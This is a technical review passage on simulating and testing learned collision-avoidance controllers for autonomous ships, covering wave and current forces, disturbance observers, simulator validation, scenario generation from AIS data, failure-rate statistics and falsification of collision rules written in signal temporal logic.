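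Waves exert two forces on a ship. One oscillates quickly with each wave, grows in proportion to wave height and averages about zero. The other, the drift force, is much weaker and is steady or changes slowly. It arises partly because the hull reflects some of the waves, and it grows with the square of wave height. A controller has to compensate for the drift force or the ship will leave its path. It should mostly ignore the oscillation, because the rudder acts too slowly to cancel it and trying to do so wears out the steering gear.

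Sheltraw and colleagues' simulator uses the height of the water at many points on the hull to determine how much of the hull is submerged, and the resulting buoyancy lifts and tilts the boat. This force acts vertically, so the waves rock the boat, but the published description includes no slow sideways drift.

*An environmental disturbance observer framework for autonomous surface vessels* (Menges and Rasheed, 2022) uses a much simpler wave force, F(1 + sin t), which combines a constant push with an oscillation that has a period of 6.3 seconds. But all the waves are identical, so a policy trained on them could learn their rhythm.

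### What the published simulators include

| Study | Current | Wind | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues; Waltz and Okhrin | none | none | none |
| Vaaler and colleagues | random walk in speed and direction | part of one random force | part of the same random force |
| Cui and colleagues | main flow plus a small random part | no term in the ship equations | no term in the ship equations |
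| Sheltraw and colleagues | speed relative to the water | load from apparent speed and angle | buoyancy on a JONSWAP-type sea |
| Menges and Rasheed (test of an estimator, no training) | force that settles slowly | pulsating force | oscillating force |

Vaaler and colleagues model the random force as the sum of a slow random walk and white noise, which is random variation without memory. They limit the forces along and across the ship to about 20% of the maximum thrust, and the turning moment to about 10% of the maximum steering moment. This is a reasonable way to test whether a controller tolerates unexplained pushes.

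It does not represent weather. The forces act along the ship's own axes, so a push from port remains a push from port after the ship has turned around. In real wind, the load changes with every turn, and an avoidance manoeuvre may expose the ship's side to a gale. The figure "20% of thrust" is also not tied to any wind speed or wave height. A real ship's operating envelope is defined in those units, so somebody would have to convert the figure before using the test results.

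Sheltraw and colleagues report that an earlier training simulator for surface vessels, whose policies had run on real boats, represented current as a constant force and torque. This force stays the same whether the boat drifts with the water or moves against it. With enough thrust, the simulated boat can always overcome it, so the limit in the crab-angle table doesn't appear. Sheltraw and colleagues' own equations treat current correctly, but their list of training variations includes ranges for wind and not for current, even though they tested the boat in a river.

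### Estimating a force that no sensor measures

Ships normally have no sensor for the total force of the sea on the hull. A disturbance observer estimates this force by predicting the ship's motion from the known commands and attributing the difference between the predicted and measured motion to the environment.

Menges and Rasheed derive such an observer for surge, sway and yaw together. The principle is easier to follow in one direction. Suppose a ship of mass m and damping d obeys

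m dv/dt = −d v + τ + f,

where τ is the known thrust and f the unknown force. The observer keeps an internal variable ζ and computes the estimate f̂ as follows:

f̂ = ζ + Γ m v, with dζ/dt = −Γ(−d v + τ + f̂).

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the other two gives

df̂/dt = Γ(f − f̂).

The estimate therefore moves towards the true force, faster when the gap between them is larger. The gain Γ sets how fast it moves for a given gap. The method needs measured speed but not measured acceleration, which would be much noisier.

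The derivation of the full observer assumes that the force hardly changes over short intervals. With a constant force, the gap shrinks to 37% of its size every 1/Γ seconds. If the force changes by up to θ per second, the gap settles to at most θ/Γ. Menges and Rasheed prove a similar bound, which in this simplified case is θ/√(2Γ − 1) and requires Γ to exceed 0.5.

The method therefore suits current better than waves. If the force oscillates at frequency ω, the estimate reproduces a fraction Γ/√(Γ² + ω²) of its amplitude. Vaaler and colleagues use gains Γ of 0.08 to 0.1, which are too low for the published proof, although the simpler bound θ/Γ still holds. At a gain of 0.1, the estimate captures more than 99% of a force that rises and falls over ten minutes, but only 10% of a wave force with a period of 6.3 seconds. The estimate of that wave force also lags by almost a quarter of a period.

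This is often desirable for holding a course, since the controller should respond to the drift and not to every wave. But it also means that the estimate can miss the peak force, which is a problem for a safety filter that has to predict the next few seconds of motion.

A higher gain lets the estimate follow the waves but also amplifies measurement errors. Menges and Rasheed could raise the gain Γ to 18 with a measurement every 0.1 seconds. Any error in the measured speed is multiplied by Γm, the gain times the ship's mass, in the estimate. For Vaaler and colleagues' model ship, which has a mass of about 26 kg including added mass, an error of 0.01 m/s produces a false force of 0.03 N at a gain of 0.1. At a gain of 18, the false force is 4.6 N, more than twice the ship's maximum thrust. Menges and Rasheed therefore smooth the measurements more heavily when the noise increases, which adds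 delay.

The observer also cannot separate the force of the sea from errors in the ship model. If the model has too little drag, the missing drag shows up as a headwind or an opposing current. In simulations of a small driverless ferry under a slowly changing force like that of a current, Menges and Rasheed found that the estimates were fairly accurate as long as errors in the model's parameters stayed below 10%, but useless when the errors reached 30%.

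### Roll, shallow water and nearby hulls

In the three-degree-of-freedom model, the ship stays level, in deep water and far from everything else. Leaving out roll, pitch and heave is usually harmless for a large ship in a moderate sea, but not for a small boat in waves. If a boat rolls 5°, the beam from a horizontal laser scanner mounted 2 m above the water hits the surface only 23 m away on the lower side, and the reflection may look like an obstacle. On the higher side, the beam may pass over a low boat. Pitching can lift a propeller partly out of the water and reduce thrust, and heave matters where there is little water under the keel.

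Shallow water also affects steering. When the depth is only a few times the draught, the water has less room to flow under the hull, so it resists sideways motion and turning more strongly. The ship needs more room to turn, and at speed it sinks deeper. A simulator that uses fixed deep-water values for M and D will underestimate the turning circle.

Uneven water pressure near a bank tends to pull a ship's stern towards the bank and push its bow away. Two ships passing close together push and pull on each other in a similar way. The National Academies' *Simulated Voyages* (1996), on mariner training, noted that pilots need very accurate models of such effects, while a simpler model may be enough to teach beginners the basics. Similarly, a simulator for learned controllers should model these effects for overtaking in a narrow channel, but need not for a crossing in open water at a distance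 of 500 m.

Cui and colleagues trained their policy to enter a port through an opening in a breakwater. Their ship equations include the forces from the water on the hull, the propeller and the rudder, but not the effects of banks or other ships. This omission may be acceptable for the 17-ton boat they later used, but it would be serious for a tanker in the same entrance.

### Checking the simulator against the ship

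Engineers traditionally check a simulated ship by putting it through the sea trials used for the IMO manoeuvring limits and comparing the results with the real ship's. In the turning-circle trial, the ship turns at full rudder, and engineers compare the distances it travels. In the zig-zag trial, the helmsman holds 10° of rudder to one side, then reverses it each time the heading reaches 10° off the original course, and engineers compare the angles by which the ship overshoots.

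A model's agreement with a trial is good evidence that it is accurate in calm, deep water at the trial's speed, but little evidence that it is accurate for slow manoeuvres in a harbour. Partly for this reason, the SIMVAL project investigated individual ships from 2013 to 2016. *Outcomes from a Study of Validation of Ship Specific Models*, by Berg and Selvik, describes the project. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind it, planned low-speed tests with masters and pilots in addition to the standard trials (SINTEF, 2013). At about the same time, Berg reviewed earlier work and concluded that nobody in maritime simulation had produced a good description of how to validate shiphandling models.

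The measured track is also uncertain, because wind and current pushed the real ship during the trial. *Validation of ship manoeuvring models using metamodels* (2017) proposes building the benchmark from several recordings of a trial. The ship's dynamics are the same each time while the disturbances vary, so repetition helps to separate the two.

A stricter test replays the recorded rudder and propeller commands in the simulator and compares the whole simulated track with the recorded one. Small errors accumulate quickly. If the simulated ship turns 0.1° per second too fast, after a minute at 5 m/s its heading is 6° off and its position is about 16 m to the side. After two minutes it is over 60 m away. The engineer therefore has to choose a time span that matches the use, such as the length of an avoidance manoeuvre, and should test against recordings that were not used to fit the model.

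An experiment by Sheltraw and colleagues shows how much the choice of manoeuvres matters. They fitted their simulator to recordings of the real boat twice, once using four different manoeuvres and once using only the zig-zag. Policies trained in the two versions earned similar rewards in training. On the river, over three runs each, the policy from the four-manoeuvre version had a root-mean-square cross-track error of 0.42 m, while the policy from the zig-zag version missed a turn and had an error of 2.9 m.

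The fitted parameters suggest why. The team allowed each parameter to move by up to 30% from a value measured beforehand. The boat's resistance to turning ended almost exactly at the lower limit in the first fit and at the upper limit in the second. So the zig-zag recording alone did not determine this parameter reliably, and the limit may have set its value even in the better fit.

Delays also need to be measured. In Sheltraw and colleagues' simulator, thrust takes 0.15 seconds to complete 63% of a change, commands below 5 N produce no thrust, and observations contain random errors. For traffic, the age of the data matters more. If a target ship approaches at 5 m/s, a 3-second-old position report shows it 15 m too far away.

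Published guidance now covers the whole procedure. DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) starts with the risk of the application, which determines how much confidence in the model is needed, and then calls for checks on the supplier and the model itself. A later DNV presentation describes this risk as the model "fooling the user".

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which assesses ships as DNV does, recommends three checks in its *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024). The first is whether the assumptions are reasonable for the purpose, for example whether three degrees of freedom are enough. The second is for errors in the code and the numerical method. A simple test for a ship simulator would be to switch off the engine in a steady current and see whether the ship ends up drifting at the speed of the water. The third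 compares results with the real system.

ABS also offers a sample formula for how strongly a simulation influences a decision:

influence = 2a + 2 − s,

where a is 0 if the simulation only informs, 1 if it supports a recommendation to a person and 2 if the decision is automatic, and s runs from 0 for no other evidence to 2 for ample data from the real or a similar system together with a second credible model. Suppose an assessor relies on simulated encounters to recommend a collision-avoidance controller. With no other evidence the score is 4, which counts as high influence, and with limited sea-trial data it is 3, or moderate. Since a wrong decision could immediately endanger people, the simulation falls into the highest criticality class in both cases, and ABS strongly encourages the full procedure.

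The guidance also recommends validating the model, where possible, under the conditions in which it will be used. If the conditions differ, an organisation may still accept the simulator with restrictions. For a ship model checked only in calm-water trials, those restrictions would have to cover strong wind, waves and shallow channels, even if the controller has passed many simulated encounters in those conditions.

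## Testing in random scenarios and what the counts show

A simulation run covers only one situation, so testers run many scenarios and count the failures to support a safety claim about every situation in the operating envelope. The count's value as evidence depends on how they choose the scenarios and define failure.

### Building a scenario

A scenario generator draws the details of each run at random from ranges the tester sets. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) does this for two ships in open water. Own ship starts in a box 3 km wide and 2 km deep, heads within 10° of north at 7.5 m/s, and has to reach a goal about 10 km away. For a crossing, the target ship starts 4 to 6 km east of the centre and heads within 30° of west at 2.5 to 12.5 m/s. Small random accelerations bend the target ship's track. The run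 ends when own ship reaches the goal, when the two ships' safety zones touch, or after 80 steps of 15 seconds.

Scenarios near land also need a path and a rule for placing obstacles, such as the 20 circles in the 2019 training scenes. Scenarios with weather need randomly drawn values for current, wind and waves.

Random scenarios may contain few dangerous encounters even when the ranges they are drawn from look dangerous. Suppose own ship starts 5 km south of the centre and the target ship 5 km east of it, both heading for the centre, and neither turns. If both travel at 7.5 m/s, they collide after 667 seconds. If the target ship travels at only 2.5 m/s, they never come closer than 3.2 km and neither has to manoeuvre. Müller and colleagues designed their ranges to produce encounters, but a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had to give way in only 21% of 10,000 random test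 scenarios.

Scenario generators also discard some draws, for instance when an obstacle lands on the goal. Testers should set the rule for discarding draws before testing. Meyer and colleagues left out unrealistic situations when they chose examples from their random scenes. That is harmless for illustration, but in a count it would let a tester drop failures that look odd.

### The Imazu problems

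Hand-made encounters waste fewer runs than random ones. A commonly used set, the Imazu problems of 1987, fixes the target ships' starting positions and headings in 22 encounters. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) applies them to a fast hydrofoil vessel and lists one target ship in cases 1 to 4, two in cases 5 to 11 and three in cases 12 to 22. In case 4, the target ship should give way but fails to act in time, so own ship has to avoid it. This tests the stand-on vessel's duties, which many experiments leave out.

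Waltz and Okhrin report that their tanker policy completed the 18 problems with several target ships without a collision. It also passed their own set of single-ship encounters, the "Around the Clock" problems. These results are good evidence that the policy can resolve textbook conflicts in a calm sea, but they do not give a failure rate, because the problems are not a random sample of real traffic. Repeating a case adds no information, since a deterministic policy in a calm simulator produces the same track every time. The set is also well known, so a team can adjust its reward until all 22 cases succeed.

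In their tests of the collision risk index, Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues turned fixed encounters into small sets of random variants by changing the angles slightly, which let them measure success rates.

Hand-made scenarios can also include behaviour that recordings rarely contain. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) tests a conventional controller against a ship that ignores the rules and against two ships that suddenly make dangerous manoeuvres close by.

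### Recorded traffic and the Trondheim Fjord

AIS data record real vessel traffic. Meyer and colleagues combined them with terrain data to build three test areas in and around the Trondheim Fjord in Norway.

| Area | Own ship's task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trondheim | Cross the fjord from the city to the village of Vanvikan | Crossing traffic, mostly larger ships |
| Ørland-Agdenes | Join two-way traffic in the entrance region and follow the path to the fjord's opening | Head-on meetings and overtaking |
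| Froan, or Sørbuøya in later work | Pass through a cluster of small islands, then join the traffic to and from the main island | Fixed obstacles, and small fast vessels in a narrow strait |

The team's controller got lost in the Froan archipelago. It had no trouble with the islands unless a ship appeared in the narrow part, so separate tests with islands and with ships would not have revealed the problem.

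The traffic data are AIS records from 26 January to 6 February 2020, with a position every 2 to 20 seconds. They include no summer traffic, and they lack many small boats because AIS is compulsory only for vessels of certain sizes. The terrain model has a 10 m grid and describes only land, so a policy can pass these tests even if it sails over submerged rocks.

Vaaler and colleagues reused the three areas with ships drawn at random from an AIS database. This gives more variety than one fixed recording, but a map crowded with tracks does not guarantee many encounters, because two ships can use the same water an hour apart and never meet.

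Some studies take even less from the recordings. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vessels* (2021) draws 30 obstacles from AIS data for each run but keeps them still, so only the layout of the traffic is realistic. However, it trains controllers on a map of Halifax and also tests them in Montreal, which is a harder check than new traffic in familiar water.

*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of scenarios so far. It contains 141 million AIS records from more than 30,000 vessels in eight areas of the Singapore Strait during 2024. In each scenario, a policy takes over one recorded ship and must reach the place where that ship anchored or left the area. The team trains on data from January to September and tests on data from October to December, with 21,341 test scenarios in anchorages and 91,110 in traffic lanes and intersections.

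The records are about three minutes apart, and the simulator joins them with straight lines. If a ship moving at 5 m/s turned 90° halfway between two records, the straight line would pass 318 m from the point where the ship turned. In one of the anchorage areas, the median closest approach in the recorded human traffic is 76 m, so such an error could create a near miss or remove one.

### Target ships that do not react

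In replayed traffic, each target ship repeats its recorded track whatever own ship does. This can make a test too hard. If own ship arrives a minute later than the recorded vessel did, a target ship may sail straight into it, although a real officer would have turned.

Replaying recorded traffic can also make a test too easy. If the recorded target ship turned to starboard to avoid the vessel that the policy has replaced, it will make the same turn in every run, even if own ship does nothing. The policy then gets credit for resolving a conflict that a human officer on the other ship resolved.

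One remedy is to let the policy steer every ship. Pham and colleagues tested this in the traffic lanes and intersections, and collision rates were generally higher than when the policy steered one vessel among replayed ships. But copies of one policy may cooperate in ways that real ships would not. For example, copies that all turn to port when meeting head-on would pass safely but break Rule 14 every time.

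Müller and colleagues instead challenge their controller with scenarios in which the target ship is programmed to follow the rules. The target ship holds its course and speed when it must stand on, and turns to starboard in a head-on meeting. Real traffic also includes ships that break the rules, so a good test needs both kinds of ship, in known proportions.

### What to measure

| Measure | How it can mislead alone |
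|---|---|
| Collision rate | A vessel that stands still may score perfectly, and the count depends on how the tester defines a collision |
| Closest distance | An average hides single near misses, and wide margins may come from huge detours |
| Rule compliance | A rule may count as obeyed because the situation it governs never arose |
| Path progress or arrival | A run may count as an arrival even after a collision |
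| Cross-track error | A low value may mean that the vessel did not give way |
| Time | A fast run may have cut ahead of another ship, and a time limit may end a run just before a collision |

Pham and colleagues' results show how far these measures can diverge. The table compares three methods in one anchorage area and tests one of them again in a second area. The track predictor forecasts the whole voyage at the start and never corrects the forecast. The imitation policy learns to copy recorded ships. The third method uses reinforcement learning on recorded data to choose the best of 16 proposals from the imitation policy.

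| Method and area | Reached the goal | Collided | Median closest distance | Mean distance from recorded track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track predictor, AEW | 53.2% | 24.4% | 70.8 m | 16.8 m |
| Imitation, AEW | 89.4% | 20.4% | 87.8 m | 23.2 m |
| Best of 16, AEW | 96.7% | 20.5% | 87.2 m | 31.8 m |
| Imitation, AESPA | 93.1% | 45.1% | 8.5 m | 26.8 m |

The track predictor stays closest to the recorded track but misses almost half of its goals. The best-of-16 method reaches the most goals in the first area but does not reduce collisions. In the last row, the collision and arrival percentages add up to 138%, so at least 38% of the runs must have included both.

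A collision here means that two hulls overlap, based on each ship's length and width. An earlier simulator, ShipNaviSim, counted any approach within 555 m as a near miss. In an anchorage where human crews routinely pass at 76 m, that threshold would flag most ordinary voyages.

The distance from the recorded track also differs from the cross-track error. A ship that follows the track exactly but two minutes late has a cross-track error of zero and may still be hundreds of metres from its recorded position.

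A useful report gives several measures for the same runs and lists the worst runs individually. It should also state whether a run continues after a collision, because a simulator that stops at the first collision cannot record a second.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all scenarios. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

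p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

When a controller passes every randomly sampled scenario, the number of scenarios determines a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the controller would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. When it fails some scenarios, the binomial distribution gives the corresponding bound or interval.

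| Failures and runs | What the result supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 in 1 | Failure rate below 95% |
| 0 in 100 | Below 3.0% |
| 0 in 300 | Below 1.0% |
| 3 in 300 | Between 0.2% and 2.9% |
| 0 in 30,000 | Below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 | Below 0.016% |

Heiberg and colleagues' policy had no failures in 100 runs of each of three encounter types, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% in each type. Pooling the 300 runs lowers the bound to 1%, but only for traffic in which the three types are equally common. On a route where nearly every encounter is of one type, the bound is still about 3%.

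A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000. Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance, because those who keep adding runs until the bound looks good will approve a bad controller too often. If the team retrains the controller after the failure, it has to restart the count from zero, preferably with new scenarios.

Testing a controller in thousands of random scenarios need not take much computing time. Pham and colleagues' simulator runs their imitation policy at about 22,400 steps per second on a consumer graphics card. An average training scenario in the AEW anchorage has 87 steps, so 30,000 scenarios of that length would take about two minutes. But in the simulator's basic setting, the policy simply moves the ship a certain distance at each step, within loose limits, and a simulator that includes the hull and propeller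 forces described earlier is slower.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The 7,600 test scenarios in the AEW anchorage come from 92 days, or about 83 a day, and scenarios from the same afternoon may share many of the same ships and the same current. With m scenarios per day and a correlation c between the results of any two on the same day, the effective number of runs is approximately

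n / (1 + (m − 1)c).

A correlation of only 0.05 between runs from the same day would make 7,600 runs about as informative as 1,500 independent ones. A tester can account for this by treating whole days, rather than single runs, as the units when calculating the interval.

Test scenarios should also not be used to choose the controller. Pham and colleagues first chose the best saved version of each policy by its results on the test set. When they repeated the work using October to choose and November and December to test, the share of goals reached fell by 0.19 percentage points on average. That effect is negligible here, but a similar increase in failures would invalidate a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

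Each bound holds only for the distribution of scenarios that the generator sampled. Policies trained separately for two Singapore anchorages with the imitation method collided in 20% of runs in one and 45% in the other. A tester can move the combined collision rate anywhere between those values by changing how many scenarios come from each area. More runs make the estimate more precise for the chosen mixture but don't correct for differences between that mixture and the ship's actual route.

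### From a scenario to an hour at sea

An operator needs to know how often a failure will happen in service. If the ship meets encounters of type i at a rate of nᵢ per hour, and the controller fails in a share pᵢ of them, then

failures per hour = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

The same test result could be acceptable on one route and unacceptable on another, because some routes have more frequent encounters. In a busy strait with two encounters an hour, a controller that fails once in 10,000 encounters, whatever the type, fails on average once in 5,000 hours, which is less than a year of continuous sailing. In open water with one encounter every 20 hours, it fails on average once in 200,000 hours, or about 23 years.

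Müller and colleagues' scenarios last at most 20 minutes, so 30,000 of them make up at most 10,000 simulated hours. Dividing the number of failures by these hours would be wrong, because the generator is designed to produce an encounter in each scenario, whereas a real ship may sail for hours without meeting another vessel. Short encounter scenarios also miss failures that develop slowly, such as a growing position error on a long passage. These failures need their own tests and their own term in the sum.

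### Which encounters the tests reached

Random tests may produce a low failure rate without ever including some classes of encounter. To check coverage, testers describe each encounter by a few numbers and count the runs for each combination. With 12 directions of approach, 12 relative courses, four ranges of closest distance and three speed ratios, there are 1,728 combinations, before adding weather or a second target ship.

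Testers should count encounters in the completed runs, because the controller influences which encounters develop. On the same 10,000 random scenarios, Müller and colleagues' differently trained controllers had to give way in 33 to 38% of runs, compared with 21% for the ordinary one.

Coverage alone is weak evidence, because one successful run in a combination leaves an upper bound of 95% on its failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1% for every combination would take 300 successful runs in each, or 518,400 in total, so testers have to decide which combinations matter most.

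AIS data contain few examples of the most dangerous combinations, since near misses are rare. The recordings also show what happened after people had acted. Two ships that passed safely at 500 m may have been on a collision course until one of them turned, and a test needs to reproduce the situation before that turn.

In *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) try to fill this gap by building encounters out of separate voyages. They took a year of AIS data from a small part of the Singapore Strait and kept 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks. For each direction they trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a track into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the track from them. Varying those numbers produces new tracks that resemble the recorded ones.

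The team generated 1,000 tracks per direction and used 192 from each direction to build encounters. For crossing and head-on meetings, the program pairs every northbound track with every southbound one and shifts their timing by up to five minutes either way in 30-second steps, which gives 774,144 combinations. The program keeps those in which the ships come within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) of each other and their predicted closest approach meets further conditions. Each scenario also includes the time before and after the encounter, so a tester can see whether own ship returns to its path.

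The area covered by the generated tracks, measured as a rectangle around them, was 98.0% of the real area for northbound ships and 99.8% for southbound ones. This is a weak measure of variety, because tracks can cover the same rectangle without including the same manoeuvres. The team had also removed tracks outside the main traffic flow before training, so the generator had little chance to learn behaviour that would be valuable for testing, such as a ship turning back or drifting across the fairway.

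The resulting crossings cluster around a relative course of 90° and the head-on meetings around 180°. Few meetings probably fall between these values, where a controller may apply the wrong rule.

Sun and colleagues describe their examples as close encounters without a collision. But the median southbound ship is 183 m long and extends about 91 m in each direction from its middle, so two positions 93 m apart do not always leave space between the hulls. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios do not fully capture how ships respond to each other.

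### Testing rare encounters more often

When testers can run only a limited number of simulations, they may prefer to use them on difficult cases. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) proposes a neural network that selects scenarios likely to challenge the controller. The controller fails far more often in these scenarios than in normal traffic, so the share of failed runs cannot be used as its failure rate.

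Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

p = (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that failed.

Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 is close, and the tester makes half of 10,000 runs close. Each close run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary run a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If 50 close runs fail and no ordinary run does, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 runs would have included only about ten close encounters and probably no failures.

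The estimate is much less certain than the 50 observed failures suggest. Zero failures in 5,000 ordinary runs leave an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate in ordinary encounters, which is 60 times the estimate. A single ordinary failure would have added 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, making it 21 times as large. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester already knows roughly where the failures are. If the controller has an unexpected weakness in an ordinary encounter, the tester may miss it and get an estimate that is too low.

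The tester also has to know how common close encounters are in real traffic. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from three cases among 3,000 recorded encounters, the true share could be between 0.02% and 0.29%. Even if the failure rate in close encounters were known to be exactly 1%, they could contribute anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 failures per 100,000 total encounters. More simulation cannot narrow that range, because the missing information is about real traffic.

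## Searching for scenarios in which the controller breaks the collision rules

Testers who do not know where a controller fails can use falsification, in which an optimiser searches for scenarios where the controller breaks a stated requirement. The optimiser has to score every simulated run against that requirement, so the collision rules must first be written as formulas.

### A collision rule as a formula

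Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on signals over time, such as a ship's heading. Besides "and", "not" and "implies" (⇒), it has the operators "always" and "eventually", which can carry time limits. In the version that Müller and colleagues use, the give-way duty in a crossing is roughly:

always [ crossing has persisted for 60 s ⇒ (eventually, within 75 s: a starboard turn of more than 20°) and (eventually, within 150 s: no collision risk) ].

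Both limits start once the crossing has lasted 60 seconds, so own ship has 135 seconds from the start of the crossing to make the turn and 210 seconds to end the risk.

A crossing situation exists while the target ship is in a certain sector off own ship's bow, its heading is within a certain range, and there is a risk of collision. There is a risk if the ships' safety zones would meet at their current courses and speeds, and the ships are closing fast enough to cover the distance between them within seven minutes. The head-on rule has the same structure but different angles, and the overtaking rule allows a turn to either side.

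Each number replaces a phrase that the regulations leave to judgement. The 20° stands for a turn that the other ship can notice, and the 75 seconds for early action. The team took the values from work by Krasowski and Althoff, who based them on knowledge of open-sea navigation. The values also suit the simulated ship, which at full effort needs about 53 seconds to turn 20° from a straight course, or 75 seconds to make the turn and stop turning. A ship that turns more slowly could react at once and still violate the formula.

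The formula differs from the regulations in places. A ship that avoids the collision only by slowing down breaks the formula, although Rule 8 permits changes of speed. Because "eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment, a ship could also satisfy the formula by turning 21° and immediately turning back. If the risk then returned and lasted another 60 seconds, the duty would apply again.

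A test scenario that begins in the middle of a crossing never triggers the rule, because the formula counts a crossing as persistent only if there was no crossing in the time step just before it.

### The margin on a worked track

Signal temporal logic also defines robustness, the margin by which a run meets or breaks a requirement. The margin is positive when the run meets the requirement, and the margin of a formula is computed from the margins of its parts. An optimiser needs this margin to guide its search, because a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish a run that nearly broke the rule from one that was never close.

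| Formula | Its margin |
|---|---|
| not A | minus the margin of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A at any time |
| eventually A, within a time limit | the largest margin of A before the limit |
| A ⇒ B | the larger of minus the margin of A, and the margin of B |

The basic margins have different units, such as degrees, metres and metres per second, and a large number in one unit could hide a small one in another. Müller and colleagues convert them all to seconds by dividing by the ship's maximum rate of change. For the turn, the margin is

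(starboard turn − 20°) / 0.86° per second,

where 0.86° per second is the fastest rate at which the simulated ship can turn.

Suppose own ship heads north and a target ship heads west, both at 7.5 m/s. They are on a collision course, and the crossing begins 420 seconds before they would meet. The table below compares a firm turn, which settles at 30°, with a timid one, which settles at 12°.

| Seconds since the crossing began | Firm turn | Margin | Timid turn | Margin |
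|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0° | −23.3 s | 0° | −23.3 s |
| 75 | 2° | −20.9 s | 2° | −20.9 s |
| 90 | 6° | −16.3 s | 6° | −16.3 s |
| 105 | 14° | −7.0 s | 11° | −10.5 s |
| 120 | 23° | +3.5 s | 12° | −9.3 s |
| 135 | 28° | +9.3 s | 12° | −9.3 s |

"Eventually" takes the largest value before the limit, so the turn's margin is +9.3 seconds on the firm track and −9.3 seconds on the timid one.

For the second requirement, suppose the ships are safe if they will pass at least 600 m apart. After the firm turn, the predicted distance is about 850 m. The margin here is the change in relative velocity that would bring the risk back, divided by the ship's maximum acceleration of 0.12 m/s². Its largest value before the limit is about +14 seconds. After the timid turn, the ships would pass about 370 m apart, and the margin never exceeds about −7 seconds.

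"And" takes the smaller value, which leaves +9.3 seconds for the firm track and −9.3 for the timid one.

### Vacuous compliance

If the target ship passes 5 km away, no crossing arises and the rule does not apply. The run still complies, but only vacuously, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

Testing on random scenarios can make a controller look much better than it is. The policy that Müller and colleagues trained in the ordinary way complied with the collision rules in 95.7% of random test scenarios. But it had to give way in only 21.0% of them, and in those it complied 78.3% of the time. An assessor who reads only the first figure would expect a violation in one encounter out of 23, but the rate is more than one in five when the controller has to give way.

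Implication also distorts the margin. Suppose that on the timid track the conditions for a crossing were met by a margin of only 2 seconds. The last row of the margin table then gives the larger of −2 and −9.3, which is −2. The sign correctly shows a violation, but the value now measures how close the encounter came to not counting as a crossing, so it gives an optimiser little information about the poor turn.

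Müller and colleagues therefore use interface-aware signal temporal logic to calculate two margins. The input margin measures how far a run was from triggering the rule, and the output margin measures how well own ship obeyed once the rule applied.

### What resists formalisation

Bolbot et al. (2021) argue that the collision regulations cannot be used to develop test scenarios for autonomous ships because they give no measurable criteria. A formula can replace "early" with a number of seconds, but the right number depends on the ship, the visibility and the room available. A 20° turn may be too small in the open sea and impossible in a narrow channel. Rule 2, with its exception for immediate danger, is harder still to quantify. Researchers have written formulas for it and for the stand-on duties of Rule 17, but someone still has to decide when danger counts as immediate.

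The rules can also conflict when there are several ships. If one ship is overtaking own ship while another crosses from starboard, the rules require own ship to hold its course for the overtaking ship and to turn for the crossing ship. An officer would normally give way to the crossing ship, since the overtaking ship has to keep clear anyway.

A formula that joins the two duties with "and" cannot be satisfied. If "hold course" means staying within 5° and "give way" means turning at least 20°, the joint margin in degrees is the smaller of 5 − turn and turn − 20. Its highest value is −7.5, at a turn of 12.5°. A controller that maximised this margin would break both rules by making the kind of small, ambiguous turn that should be avoided under Rule 8.

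For this reason, Müller and colleagues use only two ships and only the three rules under which own ship gives way. They argue that more complex traffic first needs a set of formal rules that a ship can always satisfy. Their compliance rates therefore do not measure compliance with the stand-on duties.

### How the search works

Müller and colleagues' search starts by drawing the two ships' initial positions, courses and speeds at random. An optimiser then proposes a complete sequence of inputs for the target ship, with one acceleration and one turning acceleration for each 15-second step. For an 80-step run, this comes to 160 numbers. The simulator runs the scenario, with the policy steering own ship, and computes the two margins. The optimiser then tries to lower this score:

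score = input margin + M, if the rule was never triggered,

score = output margin, if it was.

M is a very large number, so any run where the rule applies scores lower than any run where it does not. The optimiser first steers the target ship into an encounter, then searches for an encounter that own ship handles badly. It stops when the output margin becomes negative or after 320 simulated runs.

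The team compared three optimisers. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) samples candidate sequences from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores, and shifts and reshapes the distribution around them. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves towards the best sequence it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. Simulated annealing changes one candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse score so that it can escape a local minimum. It accepts worse scores less often as the search goes on.

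The team programmed the target ship to follow the rules because an unrestricted one could chase own ship until they collided, which would show little about the policy. If own ship still breaks the rules, the fault more probably lies with the policy.

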